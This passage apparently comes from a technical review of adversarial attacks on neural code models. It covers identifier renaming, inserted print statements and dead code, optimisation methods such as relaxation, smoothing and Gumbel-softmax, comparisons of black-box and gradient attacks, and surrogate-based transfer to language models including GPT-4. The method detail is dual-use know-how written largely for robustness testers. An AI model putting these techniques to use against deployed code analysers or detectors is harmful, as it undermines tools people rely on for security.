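About a quarter of the draws exceed the one-site limit and another quarter change nothing, so the attacker should make several draws and keep the best valid one. The attacker has to choose each site's name with a single draw from the weights, because a separate coin flip for each candidate name could select two names or none.

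The best blend may also have a much higher loss than any real program. For example, suppose a model has one-dimensional embeddings, with one name at −1 and another at 1, and the loss is $1-x^2$. An equal blend of the two sits at 0, where the loss is 1, but each name alone gives a loss of 0. The optimizer would settle on the blend, and every name sampled from it would fail as an attack.

This can't happen if the loss is linear in the weights, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and the corners are real programs. The problem therefore comes from curvature, as it does for the first-order estimate. The reported success rates measure the sampled programs, so they include any damage from rounding. But the paper doesn't compare the loss before and after sampling, so we can't tell how many failed attacks found a harmful blend but lost it in sampling.

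### Joint and alternating optimization

Joint optimization updates $z$ and $u$ together, using the same gradients. Alternating optimization updates $z$ while holding $u$ fixed, recomputes the gradients, and then updates $u$ for the new $z$. Srikant and colleagues introduced alternation because joint optimization can get stuck at a poor local optimum, where no small step helps even though much better solutions exist elsewhere.

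Because the attack multiplies each variable's switch, $z$, by the weights on its possible new names, $u$, it can easily settle on the wrong variable. Suppose the attacker may change one variable. The current blend of names for `a` would raise the loss by 0.5, and the blend for `b` would raise it by only 0.1, although the best name for `b` would raise it by 3. Gradient steps therefore turn the switch for `a` up and the switch for `b` down. As the switch for `b` falls, the gradient for its names shrinks too, and once the switch reaches 0, the attack no longer updates those names.

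Alternation doesn't remove this trap, since the names of a switched-off variable still have no gradient. But it updates the sites using the latest names, and the names using the latest sites, whereas joint optimization scores the sites using names it is about to change. The paper's argument for alternation is mainly empirical. With five sites in Python, alternating optimization reached its best result in three rounds, while joint optimization took nearly ten to reach its best result, which was lower. Each round of alternation takes two gradient computations, so alternation needed about six, compared with about ten for joint optimization.

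Later attacks deal with poor local optima in other ways. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* uses a greedy search but accepts a limited number of renamings that don't improve its score, because they may lead to a better combination. *HogVul* (2026), an attack on vulnerability detectors, alternates between renaming identifiers and restructuring the code. A new structure can make a name more effective, and the structural edits build on renamings that have already worked.

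### Randomized smoothing

A gradient describes the slope at one point. If the loss surface has many small bumps, that slope may point the wrong way. Randomized smoothing replaces the loss with its average over nearby points:

$$J_{\text{smooth}}(z,u)=\mathbb{E}\big[J(z+r\xi,\;u+r\zeta)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ and $\zeta$ are random vectors of length at most 1. The experiments used a radius $r$ of 0.01 and estimated the average from ten random draws. To save computation, they added the noise only to $u$, where it helped most.

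As a one-dimensional example, suppose the loss is $x+0.002\sin(1000x)$, which rises steadily apart from small ripples. At $x\approx0.003$ the slope is −1, so an attacker following the gradient would move in the wrong direction. The average slope within 0.01 of that point is about 1.1. Averaging the slopes at ten random points in this range gives only a rough estimate, but the estimate nearly always has the right sign.

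Why smoothing helps so much in practice is less clear, because a radius of 0.01 is very small here. Random noise of that length in a name's weights moves the blended embedding by about 1% of a typical embedding's length, whereas replacing the name with an unrelated one moves it by about 140%. Smoothing can therefore correct a gradient that is unrepresentative of its immediate surroundings, but it can't capture how the surface bends on the way to the new name.

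Longer steps are another possible explanation. The printed formula sums the losses from the ten draws without dividing by ten, which makes the gradient ten times as large. If the code does the same and keeps the learning rate of the unsmoothed attack, the smoothed attack takes steps ten times as long. Longer steps alone could help, as they can with DAMP's update rule, where a small step leaves the name unchanged. Anyone reproducing the attack should divide by ten, then vary the learning rate separately.

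Smoothing also costs more. Three rounds of alternation take six gradient computations without smoothing and up to 60 with it.

### Results on Python and Java

Srikant and colleagues tested the attack on method-name prediction with two seq2seq models, one trained on a dataset of about 150,000 Python programs and the other on one of about 700,000 Java programs. They attacked only functions whose full names the model had predicted correctly, about 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java. The attack could rename local variables, parameters and fields, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression, insert print statements, and add dead code.

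The baseline was the k-adversary of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which picks sites at random and fills them using a gradient step. The table shows the share of originally correct output tokens that each attack changed.

| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random site and random token | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Baseline (random site) | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
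| Joint optimization | 23.32% | 41.95% | 23.26% | 33.65% |
| Alternating optimization | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| Joint, with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% | 26.71% | 38.30% |
| Alternating, with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

Alternating optimization with smoothing was the strongest attack in all four tests. The 52% improvement over the baseline in the paper's abstract is the relative gain for Python with one site. The same calculation gives 38% for Python with five sites, 27% for Java with one site and 22% for Java with five. The introduction's claim of a 1.5-fold increase on both languages is therefore too strong for Java.

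Most of the effect came from the first few changes. On Python, the best attack changed about 50% of the tokens using five sites and about 60% using 20, so an attacker who wants to avoid attention has little reason to use more than five sites.

### What site choice adds and what smoothing adds

Without smoothing, alternating optimization uses the same algorithm as the baseline to fill each chosen site, so the difference between their results is a fair estimate of what choosing the site adds. Comparing alternating optimization with and without smoothing shows what smoothing adds.

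| Test | Gain from choosing sites | Further gain from smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Python, 1 site | 3.29 points | 7.09 points |
| Python, 5 sites | 6.03 points | 8.15 points |
| Java, 1 site | 3.02 points | 3.13 points |
| Java, 5 sites | 0.25 points | 7.12 points |

On average, choosing the sites added 3.1 points and smoothing added 6.4. The gain of 0.25 points on Java with five sites is so small that it could be due to chance. Smoothing helped joint optimization less consistently, adding 0.6 points on Python with one site but 6.8 with five.

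One of the paper's examples, a Python method called `__call__`, shows the two effects separately. The baseline renamed the loop variable `key` to `save`, and the model still predicted "call". Alternating optimization renamed the parameter `a` to `copies`, which also failed to change the prediction. With smoothing, it chose the same parameter but a better new name, `datetime`, and the prediction changed to "create".

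The experiments don't include smoothing at randomly chosen sites. If smoothing mainly improves the choice of names, it might help the baseline just as much. In that case, an attacker could skip the switches and lose only about three points.

Choosing the site at random is also a weak baseline. With one change allowed, an attacker can run the baseline's gradient step at every site and keep the most damaging program. For a function with 20 sites, that takes about 20 gradient computations and 20 test runs, fewer than the 60 gradient computations that smoothed alternation may need. Comparing the relaxation with this search would show how often it misses the best site. The baseline was also not clearly the best attack of its time, since *STRATA* (2020) reports that renaming variables without gradients beat most of the baseline's attacks on code2seq.

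The relaxation is easier to justify at five sites, where trying every combination takes too long. Even there, a greedy attacker could make the most damaging change first, keep it, and then look for the next. Srikant and colleagues didn't compare their method with such a search.

### Problems with the reported figures

The success rates count output tokens, so they can't be compared directly with DAMP's 94% on code2vec, which counts whole predictions. If every Java name had three tokens, a rate of 29.08% could mean that the attack made all three tokens wrong in 29% of the functions, or one token wrong in 87% of them. The true share is somewhere in between, and may be nearer the lower end because the names a model predicts completely correctly are probably shorter than average.

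In the random control, none of the roughly 30,600 random changes altered any output tokens, in either language, with either one site or five. If just one change in a thousand had worked, about 30 functions would have been affected. By contrast, some random names did work on code2vec and GGNN.

Names that fool this seq2seq model may be extremely rare, but then it is odd that a word as ordinary as `datetime` worked. Or the random changes may not have reached the model as intended. The result doesn't affect the comparison with the baseline, but it is poor evidence that random renaming is harmless. A tester should run a new random control before relying on the result.

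Srikant and colleagues don't report a success rate for renaming without the other changes. When they left out print statements, the smoothed attack's success rate fell from 30.25% to 26.46% with one site and from 51.68% to 51.24% with five. They describe this as no effect, which is fair only for five sites.

They also trained a model on Python code with all variable and parameter names replaced by placeholders. The smoothed attack changed 31.43% of its output tokens with one site and 48.54% with five, much the same as on the ordinary model. The attack evidently works even on a model that hasn't learned to rely on variable names. Field names and inserted text may account for much of its success, so measuring the effect of renaming requires running the attack with the other changes switched off.

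Both models that Srikant and colleagues attacked were seq2seq networks. They argued that code2seq is similar enough for the attack to work on it too, but left testing this to future work. They didn't attack a graph network or a transformer.

### Later work

*CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) gives some indication of how a transformer might compare. It still measures an attack's strength by the number of sites, but goes back to choosing the sites at random and filling them with a first-order step. Changing one site lowered the F1 score for Python from 33.33 to 26.16 on a model built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads tokens in order. On a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers, F1 fell from 32.60 to 30.09, a drop about a third as large.

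This suggests that the 2021 success rates may be too high for transformers, although optimized sites and smoothing might have narrowed the gap. Jia and colleagues returned to random sites because they needed attacks quick enough to generate repeatedly during training, so their choice isn't evidence against optimizing sites.

In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reused attacked programs from the 2021 study and reported a success rate of at least 21% on GPT-4. The paper's example adds a print statement and several branches that never run, so this result isn't a measure of renaming either.

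Wang and colleagues' 2026 attack on code search uses first-order estimates without a continuous relaxation, so it is still unclear whether a relaxation would find better combinations of names and replacements on that kind of transformer.

### Gumbel-softmax and other relaxations

Projection isn't the only way to keep the weights valid. The attacker can give each name an unrestricted score and use the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A popular version called Gumbel-softmax also adds random noise, so that each set of weights resembles a random choice of one name:

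$$\tilde u_t=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_t+G_t)/T\big)}{\sum_s\exp\big((\log p_s+G_s)/T\big)}$$

Here $p_t$ is the current probability of name $t$, $G_t$ is the noise, and $T$ is the temperature. Lower temperatures bring the weights closer to a one-hot vector. If the noisy scores of two names are 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of about 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring name more than 99.99%. At low temperatures, the model's inputs are therefore much closer to real tokens during the optimization, which should reduce the damage from rounding.

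Several attacks on text use this method. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) combines it with gradient steps and needs no projection, because the scores can take any value. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) uses it to replace parts of words, adding loss terms that keep the new spelling similar in appearance and length. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) draws sentences from the final distribution until one damages the translation enough. An attacker on code could do the same with little computation, since testing each draw takes only one forward pass.

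*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) is the work most similar to the $z$ and $u$ formulation. It relaxes the choices of positions and replacements, and learns how to make them from training examples before the attack. The attacker runs the optimization once and can then attack many texts without a new search for each.

Gumbel-softmax seems straightforward to adapt to renaming, as long as all occurrences of a variable share one random draw. With separate draws, the model would receive several names for the same variable, and the weights would be optimized for a program that consistent renaming could not produce.

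The starting point also matters here, because an attack that starts very close to the original name will hardly move. If the current name has a weight of 0.99, a small increase in its score raises the weight by only about 0.0099 times that increase. At a weight of 0.9999, the factor falls to about 0.0001. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports this problem for text models, where the softmax derivatives almost vanish near a one-hot vector. Projected gradient descent avoids it by changing the weights directly.

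## How much gradients gain over black-box search

A black-box attacker can also rename variables, by trying names and watching how the model's output changes. This is easier to set up than a gradient attack and works on any model that returns scores. Gradients are worth the extra trouble only if they find more adversarial names than a black-box search with the same resources.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

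The gradient attack and the black-box attack should be tested on the same trained model, because two models with the same design can score differently even before an attack. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a code2seq model on the Java-small dataset and got an F1 of 41.4. Springer and colleagues trained one on the same dataset for their attack, STRATA, and got 42.5.

A fair comparison also requires the same test programs. STRATA renames local variables, and about 17,000 of the 57,000 methods in the Java-small test set have none. On the other 40,000, STRATA's strongest version lowered F1 by 15.5 points, from 36.9 to 21.4. On the full test set, the same attack lowered F1 by only 10.9 points, from 42.5 to 31.6, because it left the 30% of methods without local variables unchanged.

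Attacks can differ in how many variables they may rename and which names they may use. ALERT uses only names that look natural in the program, while DAMP can use any name in the vocabulary. If DAMP beat ALERT, the reason might be its wider choice of names rather than its use of gradients.

An attacker who tests more names is more likely to succeed, because only one of them has to work. If each random name has a 10% chance of fooling the model, at least one of 20 will fool it 88% of the time. A gradient attack that tests 20 names should therefore be compared with a random attack that also tests 20.

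Even a comparison at equal numbers of trials leaves out the computation needed for gradients. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a white-box attack that tests $w$ names for each gradient does the work of about $w+2$ forward passes per round, compared with $w$ for a black-box attack. With 40 names per gradient, the difference is a negligible 5%, but with one name per gradient, the white-box attack needs three times as much computation.

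To measure what the gradient itself contributes, a tester should also run the same search with candidates drawn at random instead of ranked by the gradient. Someone choosing between two finished attacks can skip this step, but won't know why one did better.

### Charging DAMP for its backward passes

Yefet and colleagues' random baselines had as many trials as DAMP but used less computation. On code2vec, DAMP's seven forward and three backward passes take about as much computation as 13 forward passes. With 13 forward passes, a random attacker could run the original program once and test 12 names instead of six.

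By the calculation given earlier, that would still leave at least 11.6% of the correct predictions unchanged, while DAMP left 6.00%. So DAMP still changes more predictions when its gradient computations are counted.

On the graph networks, DAMP tested one name per gradient, so a random attacker could test three times as many. By the same calculation, the random attack could change at most 10.9% of GGNN's predictions and 12.7% of GNN-FiLM's, while DAMP changed 42.0% and 16.5%. DAMP's lead on GNN-FiLM could therefore be as small as about four percentage points, although these limits overstate the random attack's success because they assume that every program is equally easy to fool.

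The random names used to attack the graph networks were strings of random characters. Real names from other programs might have worked better, since the models were trained on real names, and an attacker can collect them without access to the model.

### Random tokens against gradient-chosen tokens

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared two attacks that differed in almost nothing except how the name was chosen. They applied one transformation to each program and filled its placeholder with either a random token or the token ranked first by gradient.

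Renaming a local variable to a gradient-chosen token lowered seq2seq's F1 by 2.2 points, compared with 0.3 for a random token. On code2seq, the drops were 2.5 and 0.0 points. Inserting a print statement with a gradient-chosen string lowered seq2seq's F1 by 6.1 points, compared with 2.7 for a random string. On code2seq, the drops were 10.2 and 3.8 points.

The gradient helped in all four tests, and it helped more with inserting print statements (3.4 and 6.4 points) than with renaming variables (1.9 and 2.5). This may be partly because a print statement fits into any method, while many methods have no local variable to rename.

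Random names may still affect individual predictions despite the 0.0, because F1 is averaged over the test set and names that help the model can offset those that harm it. In the STRATA experiments, random one-token names raised the F1 of the model trained on Java-small from 36.9 to 38.1.

A black-box attacker who can see scores can try several names and keep the most damaging one. As an invented example, suppose half of all random names raise F1 by 3 points and the other half lower it by 3. A single random name then has no effect on average. If the attacker tests three names on each program and keeps the one that gives the lowest F1, the average drop is 2.25 points, because all three names raise F1 only one time in eight. That is about the drop the gradient achieved on seq2seq, and three forward passes take about as much compute as the gradient's one forward and one backward pass. Ramakrishnan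 and colleagues' results show that the gradient's first choice beats a random first choice, but they are compatible with either attack being better at equal compute.

Random strings in print statements clearly worsened both models' performance. This is another reason to doubt the random control in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, which changed no output tokens.

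### STRATA's case against gradients

STRATA picks one local variable at random and gives it a name built from a token with a long embedding. It is based on a pattern that Springer and colleagues found in trained code2seq models. Rare tokens have short embeddings because training hardly updates them. Embeddings get longer as tokens become more common, then shorter again for the most common tokens, which appear in so many methods that they provide little information about any particular one. An attacker without the embedding table can use frequent tokens instead, since most of them have long embeddings.

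*STRATA* reports that choosing tokens by embedding length or frequency beats gradient-based renaming on code2seq. F1 fell to 74.4% of its pre-attack value with embedding length and 77.2% with frequency. With the gradient-based renaming by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, it fell only to 93.9%.

The comparison is flawed because the models were trained separately and STRATA's names have a different form. code2seq adds up the embeddings of only the first five subtokens in a name. STRATA exploits this by repeating one token five times, which makes the name's embedding five times that of the single token. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack puts only one token in the hole.

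Springer and colleagues also tested names made from one token, which shows how much the repetition contributes. The table gives F1 under attack for methods that have a local variable.

| Training data | No attack | Random token, once | Long embedding, once | Random token, five times | Long embedding, five times | Frequent token, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 36.9 | 38.1 | 36.2 | 31.0 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
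| Java-med | 56.4 | 54.8 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| Java-large | 60.8 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Python150k | 31.3 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 20.9 | 15.3 | 17.2 |

On Java-small, the dataset used for the comparison with gradients, a single token with a long embedding lowered F1 by only 0.7 points. Over the full test set, that leaves about 99% of the original F1, while the gradient attack leaves 93.9%, so STRATA with one token is the weaker attack. A random token repeated five times leaves about 90%, which makes it stronger than the gradient attack. Repeating the token is therefore enough to explain why STRATA came out ahead.

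When the attacker repeated tokens, choosing them by length lowered F1 by 5.6 to 12.8 points more than choosing them at random. For single tokens, the benefit averaged 1.8 points and was slightly negative on Java-large. These gains may be a little too high, because Springer and colleagues chose how many of the longest or most frequent tokens to use based on which cutoff gave the lowest F1 on the test data.

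A gradient attack could also repeat a token, with no extra work. For a token $t$ written five times, the first-order estimate on code2seq is $(5e(t)-e(s))\cdot g$. The factor of five doesn't change which token scores highest, so the attacker can find that token as before and repeat it. Comparing this attack with STRATA on the same model would show whether embedding length is a good substitute for the gradient. *STRATA* doesn't include this test.

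The paper does compare the two attacks on a single model, which had an F1 of 36.3 before the attacks. Gradient-based changes lowered it to 24.3 and STRATA lowered it to 21.2, but the paper doesn't specify what the gradient-based changes were. They probably went beyond renaming one variable, because the model lost 12 points, while the other code2seq model lost only 2.5 to gradient-based renaming. Judging by the F1 after its attack, STRATA appears to have used repeated tokens here too.

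Springer and colleagues also compare STRATA with the gradient attack's other transformations. The version of STRATA that uses embedding lengths beats all of them except the worst case over every transformation, but only narrowly. It left 74.4% of F1, compared with 75.3% for inserting a gradient-chosen print statement. The version that uses frequency left 77.2%, so the paper's conclusion that STRATA beats these transformations holds only for the embedding-length version.

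### Why long embeddings work

The first-order estimate itself favors long embeddings. Without the current name's constant term, the estimate for token $t$ is

$$e(t)\cdot g=\lVert e(t)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the embedding and the gradient. Of two tokens that point the same way, the one with the longer embedding scores higher. One would therefore expect tokens with long embeddings to crowd the top of the gradient's ranking, and STRATA to pick many of the same tokens as a gradient attack. This is an inference from the formula, and *STRATA* doesn't report how much the two lists overlap.

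Long embeddings should also be common at the bottom of the ranking, because the cosine can be negative. From the length, an attacker can learn how far a name moves the model's input but not in which direction. If embeddings of 128 numbers pointed in random directions, their average cosine with the gradient would be zero, while the best of 1,000 would have a cosine of about 0.29. So a gradient attacker who looked only at the 1,000 longest embeddings could still expect to gain a lot from knowing the direction.

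STRATA probably works without the gradient's direction because of curvature, though nobody has tested this explanation. When the model is confident and right, its loss is close to zero and can hardly fall, so a long move in almost any direction is likely to raise it. The second-order term of the loss grows with the square of the distance, so writing a token five times would multiply that term by about 25, which fits the large effect of repetition in the table.

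If this is right, CARROT's scoring rule could be a poor choice for code2seq, because it divides by the distance moved, which removes most of the preference for long embeddings.

The shortcut doesn't work on every model. Springer and colleagues found that tokens with long embeddings did no better than random ones on a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the tokens in both directions. They suggest that code2seq is more vulnerable because it adds up subtoken embeddings. Transformers rescale their internal vectors at every layer, so embedding length should matter less for them too.

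### What STRATA saves, and where it falls short

STRATA needs very little computation and never runs the model while it builds a program. After five minutes of preparation, a 24-core machine without a graphics card produced 20,000 attacked programs within seconds, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method took several hours on the same machine. A tester with the same several hours could draw dozens of names for each program, run the model on all of them and keep the most damaging. That would be a much stronger black-box attack than the published one, and a better baseline for measuring what gradients add.

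For targeted attacks, STRATA renames a variable to the target word repeated five times. An attack succeeds if the predicted method name contains that word. On the Java-large model, 37.1% of attacks succeeded when the target was one of the 6,000 tokens with the longest embedding vectors, compared with 3.9% when it could be any token. Results varied widely even among tokens with long vectors. For example, 70.5% of attacks targeting "redaction" succeeded, compared with 16.4% for "ixor".

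The 3.9% is the more relevant figure for an attacker who needs one particular output, because that attacker can't choose the target to suit the method. Gradients should help most with such targets, because the gradient for a targeted attack depends on the wanted label. Yefet and colleagues' results on code2vec are consistent with this, since DAMP's average success rate was well above that of copying the wanted label into the program. *STRATA* has no targeted gradient attack for comparison.

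### CARROT against a random walk

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) introduces CARROT and compares it with random renaming on seven models. The tasks are identifying which of 104 programming problems a program solves, clone detection, and defect prediction with four possible outcomes. The models are GRU and LSTM, which read tokens in order; ASTNN, TBCNN and CDLH, which are built on the syntax tree; LSCNN, a convolutional network; and CodeBERT, a 12-layer transformer.

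In each round, CARROT ranks new names for an identifier by its distance-adjusted estimate and runs the model on the top 40 (or five, for some models). If one of them changes the prediction, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, CARROT keeps the name that most lowers the correct label's probability, if any name lowers it, and starts the next round.

The random version, called a random walk, tries one random name per round and keeps it if the probability falls. So the two attacks differ in how many names they test as well as in how they choose them.

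CARROT also has a version that inserts and deletes dead code, such as `if(false);`, without using gradients. According to the paper, this version differs from the corresponding random walk only in the number of candidates, so comparing the two shows how much a larger search achieves by itself. The table gives the average relative fall in accuracy or F1 and the largest number of candidates each attack could test on one program. The random-walk averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

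| Edit | Models | Random walk | Larger search | Gradients in the larger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | GRU, LSTM, ASTNN | 57.3% (100 candidates) | 93.2% (2,000) | Yes |
| Renaming | LSCNN, TBCNN, CodeBERT, CDLH | 59.9% (40) | 77.4% (200) | Yes |
| Dead code | GRU, LSTM, ASTNN | 34.9% (20) | 78.8% (800) | No |
| Dead code | LSCNN, TBCNN, CodeBERT, CDLH | 27.8% (40) | 46.8% (200) | No |

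For dead code, testing more candidates without gradients raised the damage by 43.9 points on the first group of models and 19.0 on the second. For renaming, combining more candidates with gradients raised it by 35.9 and 17.5 points. Most of CARROT's advantage over random renaming may therefore come from testing more candidates.

The gradient may still have helped. Random renaming had already done more damage than random dead code, which left less performance to remove. On the second group, where both larger searches tested five times as many candidates as their random walks, CARROT's renaming removed 44% of the performance left after the random walk, and its dead code removed 26%. But the difference between these percentages could also come from how renaming and dead code differ as attacks.

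Running CARROT's renaming attack with its 40 names drawn at random, and everything else unchanged, would separate the two effects. This is a small change to the code, and anyone who uses CARROT to justify a white-box test should make it.

CARROT's results for CodeBERT suggest that gradient-guided renaming is stronger than random renaming, although later readers may get the impression that the random variant is best for transformers. Random renaming lowered CodeBERT's performance by an average of 61.6% over two tasks. On one of them, defect prediction, the guided version lowered F1 by more than 90%. Random renaming could have matched that only if it did very little damage on the other task. The paper says the guided version was stronger in most cases. Both exceptions it discusses are in clone detection, where CodeBERT wasn't attacked because it labelled almost every pair as different.

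### CARROT against Metropolis-Hastings renaming

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, introduced the black-box attack that serves as CARROT's main competitor. It is known as MHM, short for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, after a standard method for drawing random samples. MHM picks a random identifier and a random new name, runs the model, and accepts the change with probability

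$$\alpha=\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\Big\}$$

where $p$ is the right label's probability before the change and $p'$ its probability afterwards. MHM always accepts a change that lowers the probability and sometimes accepts one that raises it. If a renaming raises the right label from 80% to 90%, for example, MHM accepts it half the time. This lets the search leave a dead end, but it also spends trials on programs that the model finds easier.

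MHM and CARROT could test the same number of names per program, up to 2,000 on GRU, LSTM and ASTNN and up to 200 on the other four models. On average, CARROT lowered performance by 87.2% and MHM by 75.5%. The two group averages in the table above combine to about 85%, so the 87.2% may be slightly too high. This comparison is fairer than the one with the random walk, but CARROT keeps only changes that improve the attack, while MHM's rule is looser, so CARROT might do better even if it chose names at random.

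MHM was also slower than CARROT to find an adversarial program, although each of its runs took less time. On GRU, LSTM and ASTNN, it took an average of 457 runs of the model and 5.8 seconds, while CARROT took 174 runs and 2.6 seconds. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* counts a gradient computation as one run. CARROT's advantage is a factor of 2.6 in runs but 2.2 in time, which includes the backward passes. The gradients add little time because up to 40 candidates share each one.

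These averages cover only successful attacks. They may understate CARROT's advantage, because it usually succeeded on more programs, probably including harder ones. The success rate at each number of runs would be more informative, and the paper shows it for GRU and LSTM on the 104-class task. In those results, CARROT found most of its adversarial programs early, and its success rate then levelled off.

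MHM won by a wide margin on ASTNN and TBCNN in clone detection. The paper's explanation is that CARROT got stuck at local optima, which happened often on this task according to its logs. CARROT's way of making its shortlist would encourage this, because if none of the 40 names lowers the probability, the program and its gradient stay the same. The next time CARROT picks that variable, it will test the same 40 names again, while MHM draws new ones. CARROT could avoid this by moving to the next 40 names after a failed round, as Su and colleagues do in their attack on text retrievers, or by mixing some random names into each shortlist.

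The gradient directs the first trials towards promising names, so it can help more in a short attack than in a long one. Given more trials, a black-box search that keeps trying new names may catch up, or overtake a gradient search that has stopped making progress. A tester with time for thousands of trials per program should run both.

Attacks with the same success rate can differ in how visible their changes are. CARROT's developers asked nine programmers to count the unusual parts of programs that had fooled the LSTM. The programmers found an average of 0.84 per program attacked by CARROT, 0.97 with MHM and 1.02 with the random walk, and about half of CARROT's figure in unchanged programs. The developers suggest that the gradient lets CARROT succeed with fewer changes. With only 25 programs per attack, the differences are too small to conclude much from.

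### Black-box attacks compared with each other

Newer black-box attacks can greatly outperform older ones, but comparisons between them don't show how either would compare with a gradient attack. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025) describes ITGen, an attack that uses failed trials to predict which variants of a program are most promising. Across nine models, its average success rate was 48% higher than ALERT's and 70% higher than BeamAttack's.

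Neither ALERT nor BeamAttack uses gradients. If ITGen finds many adversarial programs that ALERT missed, then robustness figures based on ALERT were too high, but a gradient attack might have found the same programs or still others. A tester with access to the weights can check this by running a gradient attack with ITGen's list of allowed names and the same amount of computation.

Wang and colleagues most recently measured how much gradients contribute, in a 2026 test on code search. The gradient-free version of their attack that they compared against still used the words of the query, so it used much more information than random renaming does.

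### Like-for-like results

The table includes only comparisons in which both attacks were run on the same model, with the same kind of edit and the same number of trials or rounds. It omits STRATA against gradients because the models or the edits differed, CARROT against the random walk because the number of candidates differed, and CARROT against MHM because the search rules differed. The gradient attacks in the table used extra computation for their backward passes. Where a correction is possible, the figure in brackets is the most that random names could have achieved with equal computation.

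| Test | Measure | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, untargeted renaming (2019) | Correct predictions changed | 65.9% (at most 88.4%) | 94.0% |
| GGNN, untargeted renaming (2019) | Correct predictions changed | 3.8% (at most 10.9%) | 42.0% |
| GNN-FiLM, untargeted renaming (2019) | Correct predictions changed | 4.4% (at most 12.7%) | 16.5% |
| code2vec, targeted renaming, against TFIDF (2019) | Wanted label produced | 28.2% | 38.5% |
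| seq2seq, renaming a local variable (2020) | F1 points lost | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| code2seq, renaming a local variable (2020) | F1 points lost | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| seq2seq, inserting a print statement (2020) | F1 points lost | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| code2seq, inserting a print statement (2020) | F1 points lost | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| CodeT5+, renaming for code search, against query words only (2026) | Similarity to the query gained | 0.309 | 0.389 |

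## Working without the target model's gradients

An attacker can't compute gradients for a closed model, because its owner doesn't release the weights. Attackers usually compute them on a surrogate model instead and try the resulting names on the target. The survey *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code* (2024) calls such attacks transferability-based. Testers who own the target may also want a surrogate, since gradients take less compute on a small model.

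### The surrogate procedure

1. Choose a surrogate that performs the target's task, or train one on public code. Yefet and colleagues mention a third option, which is to query the target on many programs and train an imitation model on its answers.
2. Run both models on the unmodified programs and keep those that both get right. Otherwise, errors that the target would have made anyway count as successes.
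3. Optimize the renaming on the surrogate and write out the result as program text.
4. Run the target on that text. An attacker who can make a few more queries can submit the surrogate's ten best programs and keep the most damaging one.

The attack depends on whether a name that badly disrupts one model's predictions also badly disrupts the other's. The two models' gradients don't have to look alike, and they can't be compared number by number, because each model has its own embeddings.

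A rough calculation shows that a surrogate helps little if it agrees only weakly with the target. Suppose the damage done by 1,000 candidate names follows a bell curve on each model, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two. The best name on the surrogate is about 3.2 standard deviations above average there, but it is expected to be only about 1 standard deviation above average on the target (0.3 × 3.2). The attacker could do as well by testing four random names on the target and keeping the best.

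The same surrogate is much more useful when the attacker can query the target more times. If the attacker tests the surrogate's ten best names on the target, the most damaging should be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten random names. A surrogate that agrees only weakly with the target is therefore a poor way to choose a single name, but it can still supply a good shortlist.

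### Failed transfer or a weak attack

In 2019, Yefet and colleagues looked for transfer of adversarial examples between models trained on the same data, for example from GNN-FiLM to GGNN, and found no significant evidence of it. They gave no figures and left open whether such examples transfer at all in discrete domains such as code.

This result is hard to interpret because DAMP was already weak on GNN-FiLM. The untargeted attack changed 16.5% of GNN-FiLM's correct answers, or about 165 in 1,000. If a quarter of those programs had also fooled GGNN, GGNN would have made about 41 errors. Three random names per program caused about 38, so anyone who looked only at the total could have missed the transfer.

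To distinguish a weak attack from one that fails to transfer, the tester should run the finished programs on the surrogate and calculate the transfer rate only from those that fool it. The tester should also rename the same variables at random and run those programs on the target. If the programs that fool the surrogate do no better on the target than the random ones, the attack has failed to transfer. If hardly any programs fool the surrogate, the attack is weak and the experiment provides little evidence about transfer.

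For example, suppose attack A fools the surrogate on 100 of 1,000 programs, and 50 of those also fool the target. Attack B fools the surrogate on 900, and 90 of those also fool the target. B fools the target on more programs, even though only 10% of its successes transfer, compared with 50% of A's.

GGNN would have made a better surrogate than GNN-FiLM, since DAMP changed 42% of its answers. The kind of name may matter too, because programmers don't write strings like `scsqbhj`, so neither network can have learned much about them from the shared data. Each network's response to such names may depend on chance details of its own training.

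### From a small model to language models

In their 2023 study of transfer, Zhang and colleagues used a seq2seq model with 48 million parameters as the surrogate. They attacked 1,000 Python functions that it had named correctly, using the smoothed optimization described earlier to change up to five sites in each. They then asked five language models to pick each function's name from a list of 500 that included the right one.

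| Model | Correct before the attack | Share of those wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| seq2seq (surrogate) | 100% | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 47.4% | 25.1% |
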